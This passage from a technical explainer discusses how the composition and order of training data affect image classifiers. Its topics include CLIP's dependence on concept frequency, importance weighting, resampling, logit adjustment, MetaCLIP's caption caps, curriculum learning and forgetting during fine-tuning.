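When the training set contained no renditions, such as drawings, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Much of CLIP's success with drawings therefore comes from the drawings in its training data.

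The 2024 results are still evidence of some generalisation. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of categories. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. On new test sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Web photographs seem to show objects in enough settings to prepare a network for new backgrounds and angles, but they do not fully prepare it for pencil drawings.

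Both results would make sense if networks can combine familiar things in new ways. A network might learn what dogs look like from photographs and how drawings work from sketches of cats, and then recognise a sketch of a dog. Removing only the sketches most like the test images would then do limited damage to accuracy, while removing all sketches would do much more. The 2023 paper raises this possibility but does not settle it. A direct test would remove every sketch of a dog from the training data but keep all other sketches.

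### How accuracy depends on frequency

Even a familiar style does not help much if the object is rare. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections. For their main results, they counted an image only if the concept appeared in both the picture and its caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP.

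On average, CLIP's accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. If f is the number of training images that show the concept, then

accuracy = c + b log₁₀ f

where b is the number of points gained each time f increases tenfold. A concept that is 1,000 times rarer is three tenfold steps lower, so its expected accuracy is 3b points lower. The slope depends on the model and the test. If b were 10, accuracy would fall from, say, 75% to 45%. If b were 5, it would fall to 60%.

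The same formula shows why common concepts benefit little from more data. Suppose b is 10, and one concept has a million images while another has a thousand. Adding 1,000 images to the rare concept doubles its count and raises its accuracy by 3 points. Adding them to the common one raises its accuracy by about 0.004 points. The rare concept would need a total of 999,000 added images to catch up.

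The line describes averages over many concepts, so it cannot precisely predict accuracy on any one of them. It must also flatten before accuracy reaches 100%. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. A wormsnake, one of Udandarao and colleagues' examples, is easy to confuse with other snakes. But the pattern remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

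A further test used 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

Collecting more web data does not by itself remove this disadvantage. Concepts that were common in one collection tended to be common in the others too, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. If a collection grows tenfold and keeps the same mix, then under the formula accuracy rises by b points for every concept, and the gap between common and rare concepts stays the same until accuracy on the common ones approaches its limit.

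Larger models seem to narrow the gap. Among the high-capacity CLIP models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

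## Changing the proportions of the training data

If a model relies too heavily on whatever is most common in its training sample, engineers can try changing the proportions without collecting new photographs. They can give some images more weight in the loss, or change how often they are used in training. They can also leave the sample alone and correct the network's final step.

### Importance weights

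In ordinary training, each group of images counts in proportion to πₖ, its share of the sample. To train for a different share πₖ′, the program multiplies the loss on every image in the group by

wₖ = πₖ′ / πₖ

Training can correct a group's share of the data by multiplying the loss on each of the group's images by wₖ = πₖ′/πₖ, where πₖ is the group's share of the training images and πₖ′ is the desired share. Statisticians call wₖ an importance weight. If the group's average loss is Lₖ, the group then contributes πₖ × (πₖ′/πₖ) × Lₖ = πₖ′Lₖ to the average loss, just as it would in a sample with the desired shares. For example, if dogs fill 12% of the training images but should count as 1%, each dog image gets a weight of 1/12.

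| Group | Share of sample | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 12% | 1% | 0.01/0.12 = 0.083 |
| Everything else | 88% | 99% | 0.99/0.88 = 1.125 |

A picture without a dog now counts 13.5 times as much as a picture of a dog. The average weight is still 1, because 0.12 × 0.083 + 0.88 × 1.125 = 1.

Giving a rare group more weight is riskier. To make the 56 waterbirds on land count as a quarter of the Waterbirds data, each needs a weight of about 21, and any mistake in its label gets the same weight. The average loss also becomes noisier. When the four combinations of bird and background have equal total weight, the effective number of images is about 650 by a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each image.

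### Why the effect of weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. On the average test picture, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

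The effect fades because the network can fit every training picture. Write m for the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the other label's. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and a weight w turns it into

w e⁻ᵐ = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w therefore acts like subtracting a fixed amount, ln w, from the margin. For a weight of 13.5 that amount is 2.6, which matters if margins are around 5 but hardly matters if they are around 100. Once a network classifies every training picture correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss further only by increasing the margins, so the margins keep growing.

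For example, a dog is at position 1 on a line, a cat is at −1, and the score for "dog" is ax − c. If the cat has 13.5 times the weight of the dog, the best value of c is about 1.3. The boundary between the two labels is where the score is zero, at x = 1.3/a. When a is 5, the boundary is at 0.26, clearly closer to the dog. When a has grown to 50, it is at 0.026, almost exactly halfway between the two.

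Byrd and Lipton took the idea from proofs that linear networks settle on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later developed a theory of the effect for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their findings suggest that weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps.

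Stopping training early can preserve the effect of importance weights, as can an L2 penalty, which limits the margins by penalizing large network weights. Batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve it. None of these methods is precise. With an L2 penalty, the result depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the importance weights, so an engineer who wants dogs to count as 1% cannot rely on the weights in the table alone to produce that result.

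The weights still made little difference when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. They did this to check whether the result arose only because cats and dogs are distinguishable in principle, which makes the best answer for each picture the same under any weights. They also made one class rare and weighted the loss to compensate, but this failed to balance the predictions. The effect of the weights faded slowly, though. A language model that engineers usually train for three or four passes took more than 100 before its predictions settled. Models that see each web image only a few times may never reach that point.

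### Repeating rare images or removing common ones

Resampling changes how often images appear in training rather than how much each one counts. In one version, the program draws images from every group equally often, so it repeats the rare ones. In another, called subsampling, it deletes images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Deleting an image near the boundary can move the boundary permanently, so subsampling doesn't depend on stopping training early. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of a class changed the network's predictions, but weighting did not.

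*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares these simple methods with two more complex ones. "Just Train Twice" trains a network briefly, then trains a second network that sees the examples the first one got wrong more often. Group DRO adjusts the weight of each group throughout training to favour whichever group has the highest loss. The paper tests the methods on Waterbirds, two text datasets and CelebA, where the task is to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men are the rarest group in CelebA, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

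| Method | Group labels used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| Draw classes equally often | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Cut classes to equal size | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 69.6% |
| Draw groups equally often | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 78.4% |
| Cut groups to equal size | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 78.8% |
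| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 Waterbirds images, under 5% of the original set. This method still gave the highest score on that dataset, probably because the networks had already trained on ImageNet and so needed few images. Group DRO's lead in the last column comes entirely from one text dataset. On the other three datasets, cutting the groups averaged 82.2% and group DRO averaged 81.3%. Each pass through the data was also about seven times faster with cutting than with group DRO.

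Balancing the classes is less reliable because it can leave the shortcut intact. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds. Deleting landbirds at random until there are 1,113 of each still leaves 95% of the waterbirds over water. It also reduces the number of landbirds over water, already a small group, from 184 to about 56.

Idrissi and colleagues also confirmed that the benefit of weighting depends on limiting the training. Among models trained without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points when groups were drawn equally often, but by 1.5 points when groups were cut to equal size.

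Ordinary training did far better here than in the original Waterbirds experiment, where the worst group scored 60.0%, probably largely because of how the researchers chose their models. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate set of images with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 points for cutting the groups. Knowing which groups to check can therefore matter more than the choice of balancing method.

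### Logit adjustment

Another approach changes the classifier's logits, the scores from which it computes probabilities, and leaves the images and their weights unchanged. Aditya Menon and colleagues (a different Menon from the one behind PULSE) described it in 2021. The aim is a low balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class.

As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, the method follows from Bayes' rule. It divides out πᵧ, the label's share of the training set, which leaves only how typical the picture is of each label. For scores z, this means choosing the label with the largest value of

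zᵧ − τ ln πᵧ

where τ sets the strength of the correction and τ = 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly. This is a form of correcting outputs after training. The other version puts the correction into the training loss, which becomes

−ln softmaxᵧ(z + τ ln π)

The added term favors common labels during training, so the network has to produce a higher score for a rare label to offset it. After training, the program drops the term and uses the network's scores alone.

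*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both formulas and applies the method to a collection with 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest. The difference between the two logarithms is ln(6,472/5), or about 7.2. Suppose a picture is 100 times as typical of the rarest species as of the most common one. An ordinary classifier choosing between these two would give the rare species odds of 100 to 1,294, or a probability of 7%. After adjustment, the odds are 100 to 1, or a probability of 99%. If people photograph the common snake 1,294 times as often, 7% is the better estimate. The adjustment is right only if the rare species deserves equal attention, for example because it is venomous.

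*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that this method needs a calibrated classifier, one that is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Subtracting 7.2 has little effect on an overconfident network whose scores differ by 50. The version that adjusts the loss may also gradually lose its effect, as importance weights do. With two labels and a large margin m, the adjusted loss is approximately e⁻ᵐ times the ratio of the other label's share to the correct label's share, which is a weighted loss.

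Such corrections assume that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption fails for rare classes, because a few images cannot show every way a class can look. Five photographs of a snake might all show it coiled. The class frequencies a network has learned may also differ from the label counts, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned frequencies from the network's average output and corrects for those instead. On two collections with very uneven classes, this raised the accuracy of a range of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points, including methods that had already rebalanced the classifier.

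### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier compute features, and the last layer scores each label by a weighted sum of those features. An uneven training sample could therefore prevent the earlier layers from learning useful features or cause the last layer to weight them badly.

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), by Kang, Xie and colleagues, separated the two.

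1. Train the whole network, choosing the images in one of several ways.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer on images drawn equally often from each class.

The best features came from ordinary sampling, in which every image appears equally often and common classes dominate. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, calls this result surprising. Rebalancing helped when applied only to the last layer, and so did rescaling that layer's weights with one adjustable number and no further training. *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer improves accuracy on rare classes without changing the features.

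The same approach may work for shortcuts, according to the title of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). In the dumbbell classifier, for example, ordinary training left the dumbbell weight w₁ and the arm weight w₂ equal. If we retrain the two weights on equal numbers of pictures of held dumbbells, dumbbells alone, arms alone and neither, the arm no longer carries any information about the label, so training raises w₁ and moves w₂ towards zero without changing the dumbbell detector.

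These results qualify the idea that the training sample fixes a network's features. The sample's contents still matter a great deal, since networks trained on objects developed different detectors from networks trained on scenes. But a network can have usable features for a class that is rare in the sample, partly because it can reuse features learned from other classes. For example, a network trained on few pictures of foxes can recognise a fox's fur and ears using features it learned from dogs. Its last layer may still favour "dog", because that was usually the right answer during training.

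Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. By the utility rule, a feature is most likely to be missing when it serves a rare group in a narrow network, especially if no common group needs it. Retraining the last layer would also not affect the dogs in Deep Dream's images, because the notebook never runs that layer.

### Capping common words in web data

Engineers have to decide the proportions of a web collection before training, and the captions are often the only labels. OpenAI built CLIP's collection from a list of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. It published few other details, so Xu, Xie and colleagues reconstructed the procedure in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) and called the result MetaCLIP. Their list combines terms from WordNet with words, phrases and article titles from Wikipedia.

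They matched the list against the captions of 1.6 billion pairs. Only 16,000 terms had more than 20,000 matches, but these made up about 95% of the 5.6 billion matches. For a term with n matches and a cap of t, the program selects each match with probability

p = min(1, t/n)

The word "photo" had 54 million matches, so each has a 0.04% chance of being selected through that word. A caption usually contains several terms, and the program keeps the image-caption pair if any of them selects it. "Photo of a wormsnake" is certain to stay if "wormsnake" has fewer than 20,000 matches. Common words can therefore exceed the 20,000 cap, because they also appear in captions kept for their rare words.

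The table compares small CLIP models that each saw 12.8 billion pairs during training, including repeats. The last column averages 26 tests.

| Training data | ImageNet | Bird species | Car models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.6 billion matched pairs | 61.9% | 50.8% | 77.0% | 56.6% |
| 400 million pairs, cap of 20,000 | 65.5% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 58.2% |
| Same cap, applied during training | 66.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 58.5% |

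Throwing away three quarters of the data improved the average. Results improved most for birds but got worse for cars, which suggests that the cap removed useful pictures of cars. The method in the third row recovers a little of what the cap discards, because it draws from the full collection during training and so uses a wider range of common images.

According to the log-frequency formula that Udandarao and colleagues fitted to CLIP models, replacing pictures of a common concept with pictures of a rare one raises accuracy on the rare concept far more than it lowers accuracy on the common one. This works only if new pictures of the rare concept are available.

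Xu and colleagues found more by searching a pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs. With the cap still at 20,000, they obtained a billion pairs, and the additional ones all came from rarer terms. Raising the cap to 170,000 gave 2.5 billion. A larger model averaged 70.2% when trained on the smaller set and 69.8% when trained on the larger one. The smaller set gave better results for birds (83.1% against 80.1%), and the larger set for cars (88.7% against 86.5%).

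The method needs adjusting for other languages. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more than 300, using 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them English. A cap chosen for English is too high for a language with fewer captions, since hardly any term reaches it. The paper therefore sets a separate cap for each language, so that terms below the cap account for about 6% of the matches. A small model's ImageNet accuracy was 61.1% with one cap for all languages and 64.7% with separate caps. A model of the same size trained only on English reached 67.5%.

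That disadvantage disappeared only in the largest model. The second-largest model scored 78.8% when trained on worldwide data and 79.5% when trained on English data, while the largest scored 81.3% and 80.4%. Both worldwide models saw 2.3 times as many pairs as their English counterparts, so that the number of English pairs stayed the same. This fits the account of limited width, in which subjects compete for space in a small network.

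A wider sample helped much more with some subjects than with others. With the total number of training pairs held constant, switching the largest model from English to worldwide data raised its accuracy on landmarks from 52.8% to 65.8%, but its accuracy on Dollar Street's household objects stayed at 37.2%. People all over the world post and caption photographs of famous buildings, but they probably don't do the same for household objects such as soap.

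### Balancing images without captions

The DINO models learn from images alone, so engineers cannot count words. They use an existing network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and an algorithm then groups similar lists into clusters. To select about N images, they choose a cap n that brings the total closest to N. If cluster j has sⱼ images, the rule given in *MarineSet* (2026), which applies this method to underwater sound, is to minimise

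|N − Σⱼ min(n, sⱼ)|

For example, if three clusters contain 900, 90 and 10 images and N is 200, the best cap is 100, which selects 100, 90 and 10 images. The largest cluster's share falls from 90% to 50%, and the smallest cluster's share rises from 1% to 5%.

Clustering can recreate the dog-breed problem because it tends to divide a densely filled region into many clusters. A collection full of dogs could have dozens of dog clusters, each with its own quota. Hierarchical clustering reduces this imbalance by grouping the centres of the clusters, then the centres of those groups, and dividing the quota from the top down. *MarineSet* uses four levels, with 6,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top.

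Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* reports that the first DINO was trained on 1 million images, DINOv2 on 142 million and DINOv3 on about 12 times as many. According to *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), engineers selected the DINOv2 set from about 1.2 billion images and the DINOv3 set from about 17 billion. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes mixing the clustered images with a small amount of ImageNet's 1,000-category set.

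Balanced clusters are not always necessary. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* describes a model trained on 161 million images without balancing the clusters. It matched or beat models trained on the DINOv2 and DINOv3 datasets at tasks that need an answer for every part of a picture, such as estimating distance. The paper attributes this to the training objective. Another possible reason is that such tasks depend less on which objects are in the sample, since a dog and a sofa both have edges and surfaces.

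Other developers adopted similar methods in 2026. *Sapiens2* selected a billion pictures of people from about 4 billion images. It balanced them by pose, clothing, lighting and other attributes, using caps that people checked on small samples. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* found images by their similarity to existing datasets, then added class-balanced data because selecting by similarity can copy those datasets' imbalance.

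Developers now adjust the training data of image generators in similar ways. *WeLM-Image* (2026) sets a quota for each concept. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) sorts images using about 285,000 tags and samples 20% to 50% more often from categories that the model draws badly. *PolyGen* (2026), which trains on artificial images, applies MetaCLIP's rule to the captions, with a cap of 30 that helps reduce 100 million captions to 13.1 million.

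Equal quotas for every tag would still favour subjects with many tags. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) avoids this by arranging over 280,000 tags under 15 broad categories, which divide into 74 and then 331 narrower ones. It gives the 15 categories roughly equal numbers of images and divides each category's images evenly among its branches, down to the third level. Splitting "dog" into 120 breeds at the lowest level would therefore not by itself give dogs more images.

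*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) complicates the case for rebalancing only the last layer. It removed some captions with common words from Facebook and Instagram data and repeated those with rare words. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 7.3% in a linear probe, a test that trains a new last layer on fixed features, so the improvement must be in the features. The 2019 experiments, by contrast, found that ordinary sampling produced the best features. The results may differ because even the most common class in a labelled collection consists of useful pictures, whereas the most common words in web captions often reveal little about the image.

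### The costs of rebalancing

Repeating a rare image adds no new information. A network trained repeatedly on the same 56 waterbirds can memorise them, including irrelevant details such as a particular branch. Idrissi and colleagues trained some models that correctly classified every training image in the worst group, but all the methods were less accurate on new images from that group than on the training images.

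Removing common images has the opposite problem, as the results for cars suggest. It can also do harm when the set to be balanced is small. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) used 5,023 medical scans as examples for finding similar ones in a larger pool. Removing examples to balance the diseases left 211 to 1,326 scans and lowered the trained model's F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false findings, by 10.4% to 14.3%. The loss may come from having fewer examples. The paper also suggests that searching with balanced examples does not produce a balanced set of scans.

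Someone also has to decide what to balance. Waterbirds has group labels because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, but nobody has labelled every background in a web collection. Clustering only partly avoids this decision, because the clusters depend on what an earlier network learned to distinguish. Even with good clusters, the smallest may have too few images to balance the selection. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that, for this reason, any selection of more than 1% of its tissue images remained significantly unbalanced.

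Changing the proportions of a sample cannot add what the sample lacks. Of the 500,000 terms in MetaCLIP's list, 114,000 had no match among the 1.6 billion pairs, and capping the other terms does not create matches for them. Similarly, if every dumbbell in a training set has an arm holding it, the share of dumbbells without an arm is zero, and calculating their importance weight would require dividing by zero. Correcting this requires new photographs of dumbbells that no one is holding.

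## Changing the order of the training data

Two networks trained on the same images, each shown the same number of times, can end up different if they see the images in a different order. This can happen even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and each image moves it a tenth of the way towards 1 if it shows a dog and towards 0 if it doesn't. The model sees ten images of dogs and ten of other things.

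| Order | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Dogs first | 0.23 |
| Alternating, starting with a dog | 0.42 |
| Dogs last | 0.65 |

Every later step shrinks a picture's effect by a tenth, so the last picture counts about seven times as much as the first. Order matters less in real training. A network with millions of weights can often fit both kinds of picture, and engineers usually make the steps smaller towards the end. They also draw each batch at random, which spreads every kind of picture throughout training.

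Reordering, unlike resampling, changes when an image appears but not how often. Many experiments change both the order and the frequency. The review *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that researchers rarely separate the effect of order from that of momentum. Momentum is a running average of earlier gradients that carries over when the data change.

### Easy examples first

A curriculum is a deliberate order in which training examples are presented, usually from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, defined it as a series of training distributions

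Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

where P(z) is the distribution the network should finally learn, W_λ(z) is the weight of example z, and λ rises from 0 to 1. Easy examples have most of the weight at first. No weight may ever fall, the mix must become more varied at every stage, and all the weights are 1 at the end.

A curriculum of this kind usually changes the proportions of the training data as well as the order. Suppose half the images are easy. If a network trains on only those for the first half of training and on all the images for the second half, easy images make up 75% of the images it trains on.

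Bengio and colleagues' main image experiment used small grey pictures of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set was a narrow sample of the full set, with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks that trained on the easy set for up to 128 passes and then switched to the full set made fewer errors on new pictures than networks that never saw the easy set. The longest easy stage, which took up half the maximum training time, worked best. Training on both sets together from the start gave significantly worse results than the best easy-first schedule, so the extra pictures alone could not explain the gain.

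Bengio and colleagues suggest that easy examples smooth the loss at first, which steers gradient descent towards a better solution before the loss's finer details appear. Ten years later, *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* also reported faster learning and better final accuracy on CIFAR photographs and parts of ImageNet.

### Easy, hard and random orders compared

The largest comparison, *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), found almost no benefit from changing the order of the training data under ordinary conditions. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 models on two CIFAR collections and two collections of food photographs. They ranked each image by how reliably networks trained without it classified it. Each model began with part of the ranked list and received more of it over time, on one of 180 schedules.

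The experiments compared easy-first, hard-first and random lists of training examples. The random list is a control because its training set grows in the same way, but without ranking by difficulty. With about 100 passes through the data, no order or schedule did significantly better than standard training. On CIFAR-10, the best average result came from a random list.

Testing many schedules can make some look better by chance. If 180 schedules all had the same true accuracy, the best measured result would still be, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Wu and colleagues therefore ran standard training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as a baseline. Many schedules beat the average of the standard runs, but they had no advantage over this fairer baseline.

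Easy-first ordering helped when training was short. On CIFAR-100 it beat standard training at 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data), and by a wider margin at 352 steps (about one pass). Hard-first ordering did not help. At 352 steps even the random list beat standard training, so part of the easy-first gain came from concentrating on fewer images.

Training on easy images first also helped when the researchers scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels, but probably because the sample changed rather than the order. With 20% and 60% of the labels scrambled, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled images.

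### Newer tests of curricula

In most tests from 2025 and 2026, the order of the training data made little difference when an image classifier had enough time to train. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) divided CIFAR-10 into five sets of 10,000 images, added one set every 20 passes, and compared two network designs.

| Training | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
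|---|---|---|
| Standard, all images from the start | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Sets added in random order | 84.4% | 88.1% |
| Easiest set first | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| Hardest set first | 79.9% | 87.2% |

The first set appears in all 100 passes and the last in only 20, so the first makes up a third of the training and the last about 7%. This imbalance may explain why all the staged versions did worse than standard training. Restarting the step size at the start of each stage improved their results considerably, raising ResNet-18's hard-first result to 86.4%.

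After the first 20 passes, the easy-first network scored 69.8% and the random-order network 61.1%. Kommalage and colleagues present easy-first training as a way to save data, but the two networks had trained on different images by then, so the gain reflects which images they saw as well as when they saw them.

*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (Shin and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) separated order from exposure more carefully, although its main tests used artificial tasks without images. Training moved gradually from mostly easy to mostly hard examples, or the reverse, with the same total exposure to each level of difficulty. Easy-to-hard training gave better accuracy on the hardest level than the reverse order in 92 of 99 conditions. It also did better on hard examples than a fixed mix with the same totals, but worse on easy ones.

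These results show that order has an effect, but the effect may not come from learning the basics first. The easy-to-hard runs also ended with mostly hard examples, and the one-weight model shows how late examples can have more influence. Shin and Alvarez-Melis found much weaker effects when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data.

The effects in vision-language models are also small. In *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025), a model averaged 50.8 across eight tests after easy-to-hard training and 50.0 after hard-to-easy training. *Exploring Curriculum Learning for Vision-Language Tasks* (2024) found a benefit for small models trained on little data, which fits the gains Wu and colleagues saw in short training. In a mathematical example from *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), a curriculum likewise speeds up learning but only modestly improves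 the final result.

### Separate stages against a mixture

Order has larger effects when each stage contains a different kind of data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained models on text, image captioning and image generation, in fixed shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. It tested all six orders of training on one kind at a time, and every order did worse on visual tasks than training on all three together.

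*TPRU* (2026) found a smaller difference with three tasks about sequences of pictures, such as putting frames in order and predicting the next one. On one benchmark, models trained on the tasks in each of the six possible orders scored between 60.4% and 64.2%, and a model trained on a mixture of all three scored 65.0%. On another, the six orders scored between 39.9% and 42.6%, and the mixture scored 42.8%. The best order differed between the two benchmarks, but it came close to the mixture on both.

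### How late training overwrites earlier learning

When a narrow set comes last in training, the main risk is that the network forgets what it learned earlier. For example, a network that has learned to recognise dogs may become worse at it if it then trains only on photographs of scenes.

1. Dogs no longer appear in the batches, so mistakes on dogs add nothing to the loss.
2. Some scenes activate units that the network used for dogs. A waterfall, for example, may share the colour and texture of white fur.
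3. Gradient descent changes the weights of those units to make them more useful for scenes.
4. The same weights now respond less well to dogs. Nothing corrects them, because step 1 still applies.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe steps 2 and 3 mathematically with a simple linear model. A vector φ gives the direction and strength with which a layer encodes a feature, and a vector w gives the weights that a new task uses to read that layer. For a single feature, the average update to φ is

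Δφ = −η (γ E[f²] − β) w

Here f is how strongly the feature is present in a picture, η is the step size, and E is the average over the new pictures. The number γ = w·φ measures how much the new task's output depends on the feature, and β, the average of f times the correct output, measures how useful the feature is.

If the new pictures never contain the feature, f and β are zero and φ does not change. If they contain it but it does not help with the new task, β is zero and the update weakens the feature. With f = 1, η = 0.1 and w fixed at length 1, γ shrinks by a tenth at every step, leaving 12% after 20 steps. The feature's contribution to an old task that reads it in the same direction shrinks by the same proportion.

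The old feature can therefore suffer less damage when the new pictures are completely different from the old ones. Masip and colleagues predict the most damage when both tasks activate the same features but use them differently. They also note that weight decay, a common penalty that steadily shrinks all the weights, can weaken a feature even when no new picture activates it.

A feature can also remain in the model but become unreadable, because its direction has changed and the later layers still respond to the old one. Retraining the later layers can fix this, but it cannot recover a feature that has faded. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision model on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, then tried to make the old features readable again. Accuracy recovered for the first pair of classes but hardly at all for the others, which suggests that fading was the larger problem. They call these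 results preliminary.

### From dogs to waterfalls

The retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows such a change in a single unit. Training on scenes turned a white-dog detector into a waterfall detector, and in between, the unit's best match was first "white" and then "crystalline". This fits the idea that a feature shared by dogs and waterfalls, probably a white texture, connected the two roles.

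Units also change roles in ordinary training. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that first detects roads and later cars. The difference is that ordinary training keeps returning to the old images, which pushes the network to preserve whatever it needs for them.

The retrained network might still recognise dogs using units that did not change, so a changed label on one unit does not measure how much the network has forgotten. Measuring that would require testing the retrained network on dogs, with a new last layer if the old one was gone.

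### Why fine-tuning can reduce accuracy elsewhere

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a new and usually smaller dataset. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning, which changes every layer, with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate than linear probing on new images from the fine-tuning distribution, but 7% less accurate on images from outside it.

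The proposed explanation begins with the new last layer, whose weights are random. Its first outputs have large errors, so gradient descent changes the earlier layers to suit these random weights. This mainly changes the features of pictures like those in the fine-tuning set. The last layer adapts to the changed features, so it does not fit the features of other pictures, which have changed less.

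This suggests training the last layer first and then the whole network. The errors are already small by the second stage, so the features change less. In the same experiments, this method was more accurate than full fine-tuning, by 1% inside the fine-tuning distribution and 10% outside it. The images were the same, and all of the improvement came from changing the order in which the layers train.

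### Mixing in old data and averaging weights

Another remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier data into the new training so that mistakes on old pictures count in the loss again. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used 12.5% replay in its staged runs, which improved the results slightly but left them far below those of joint training. Replay also changes the proportions of data in each stage, so any benefit is not due to order alone.

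Developers can also reintroduce the old data in a separate stage. *MAviS* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about birds from recordings and photographs. Its developers trained it on audio, then on images, and then on audio again to restore the audio skills that the image stage had weakened. This works as a repair, but the second audio stage could in turn weaken what the model learned from images.

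Engineers can also average the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − α) w_before + α w_after

where α sets the share of the fine-tuned network. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this with CLIP and ImageNet. Accuracy on five shifted tests, including sketches and ObjectNet, was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. There is no general reason for an average of two networks to work. It can work here because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and usually stays near them, whereas two networks trained separately may use the same unit for unrelated things.

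### Can early data do lasting damage?

A child born with cataracts may never see well if surgery comes too late, because vision develops during a critical period early in life. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar period in image classifiers. They badly blurred CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a network on the blurred photographs for a while, then on the sharp originals for another 160 passes.

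If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the damage was severe and permanent, with up to three times as many errors as normal. Every network had the same number of passes with sharp images, so a shortage of them cannot explain the damage. A short period of blur also did the most harm when it came early.

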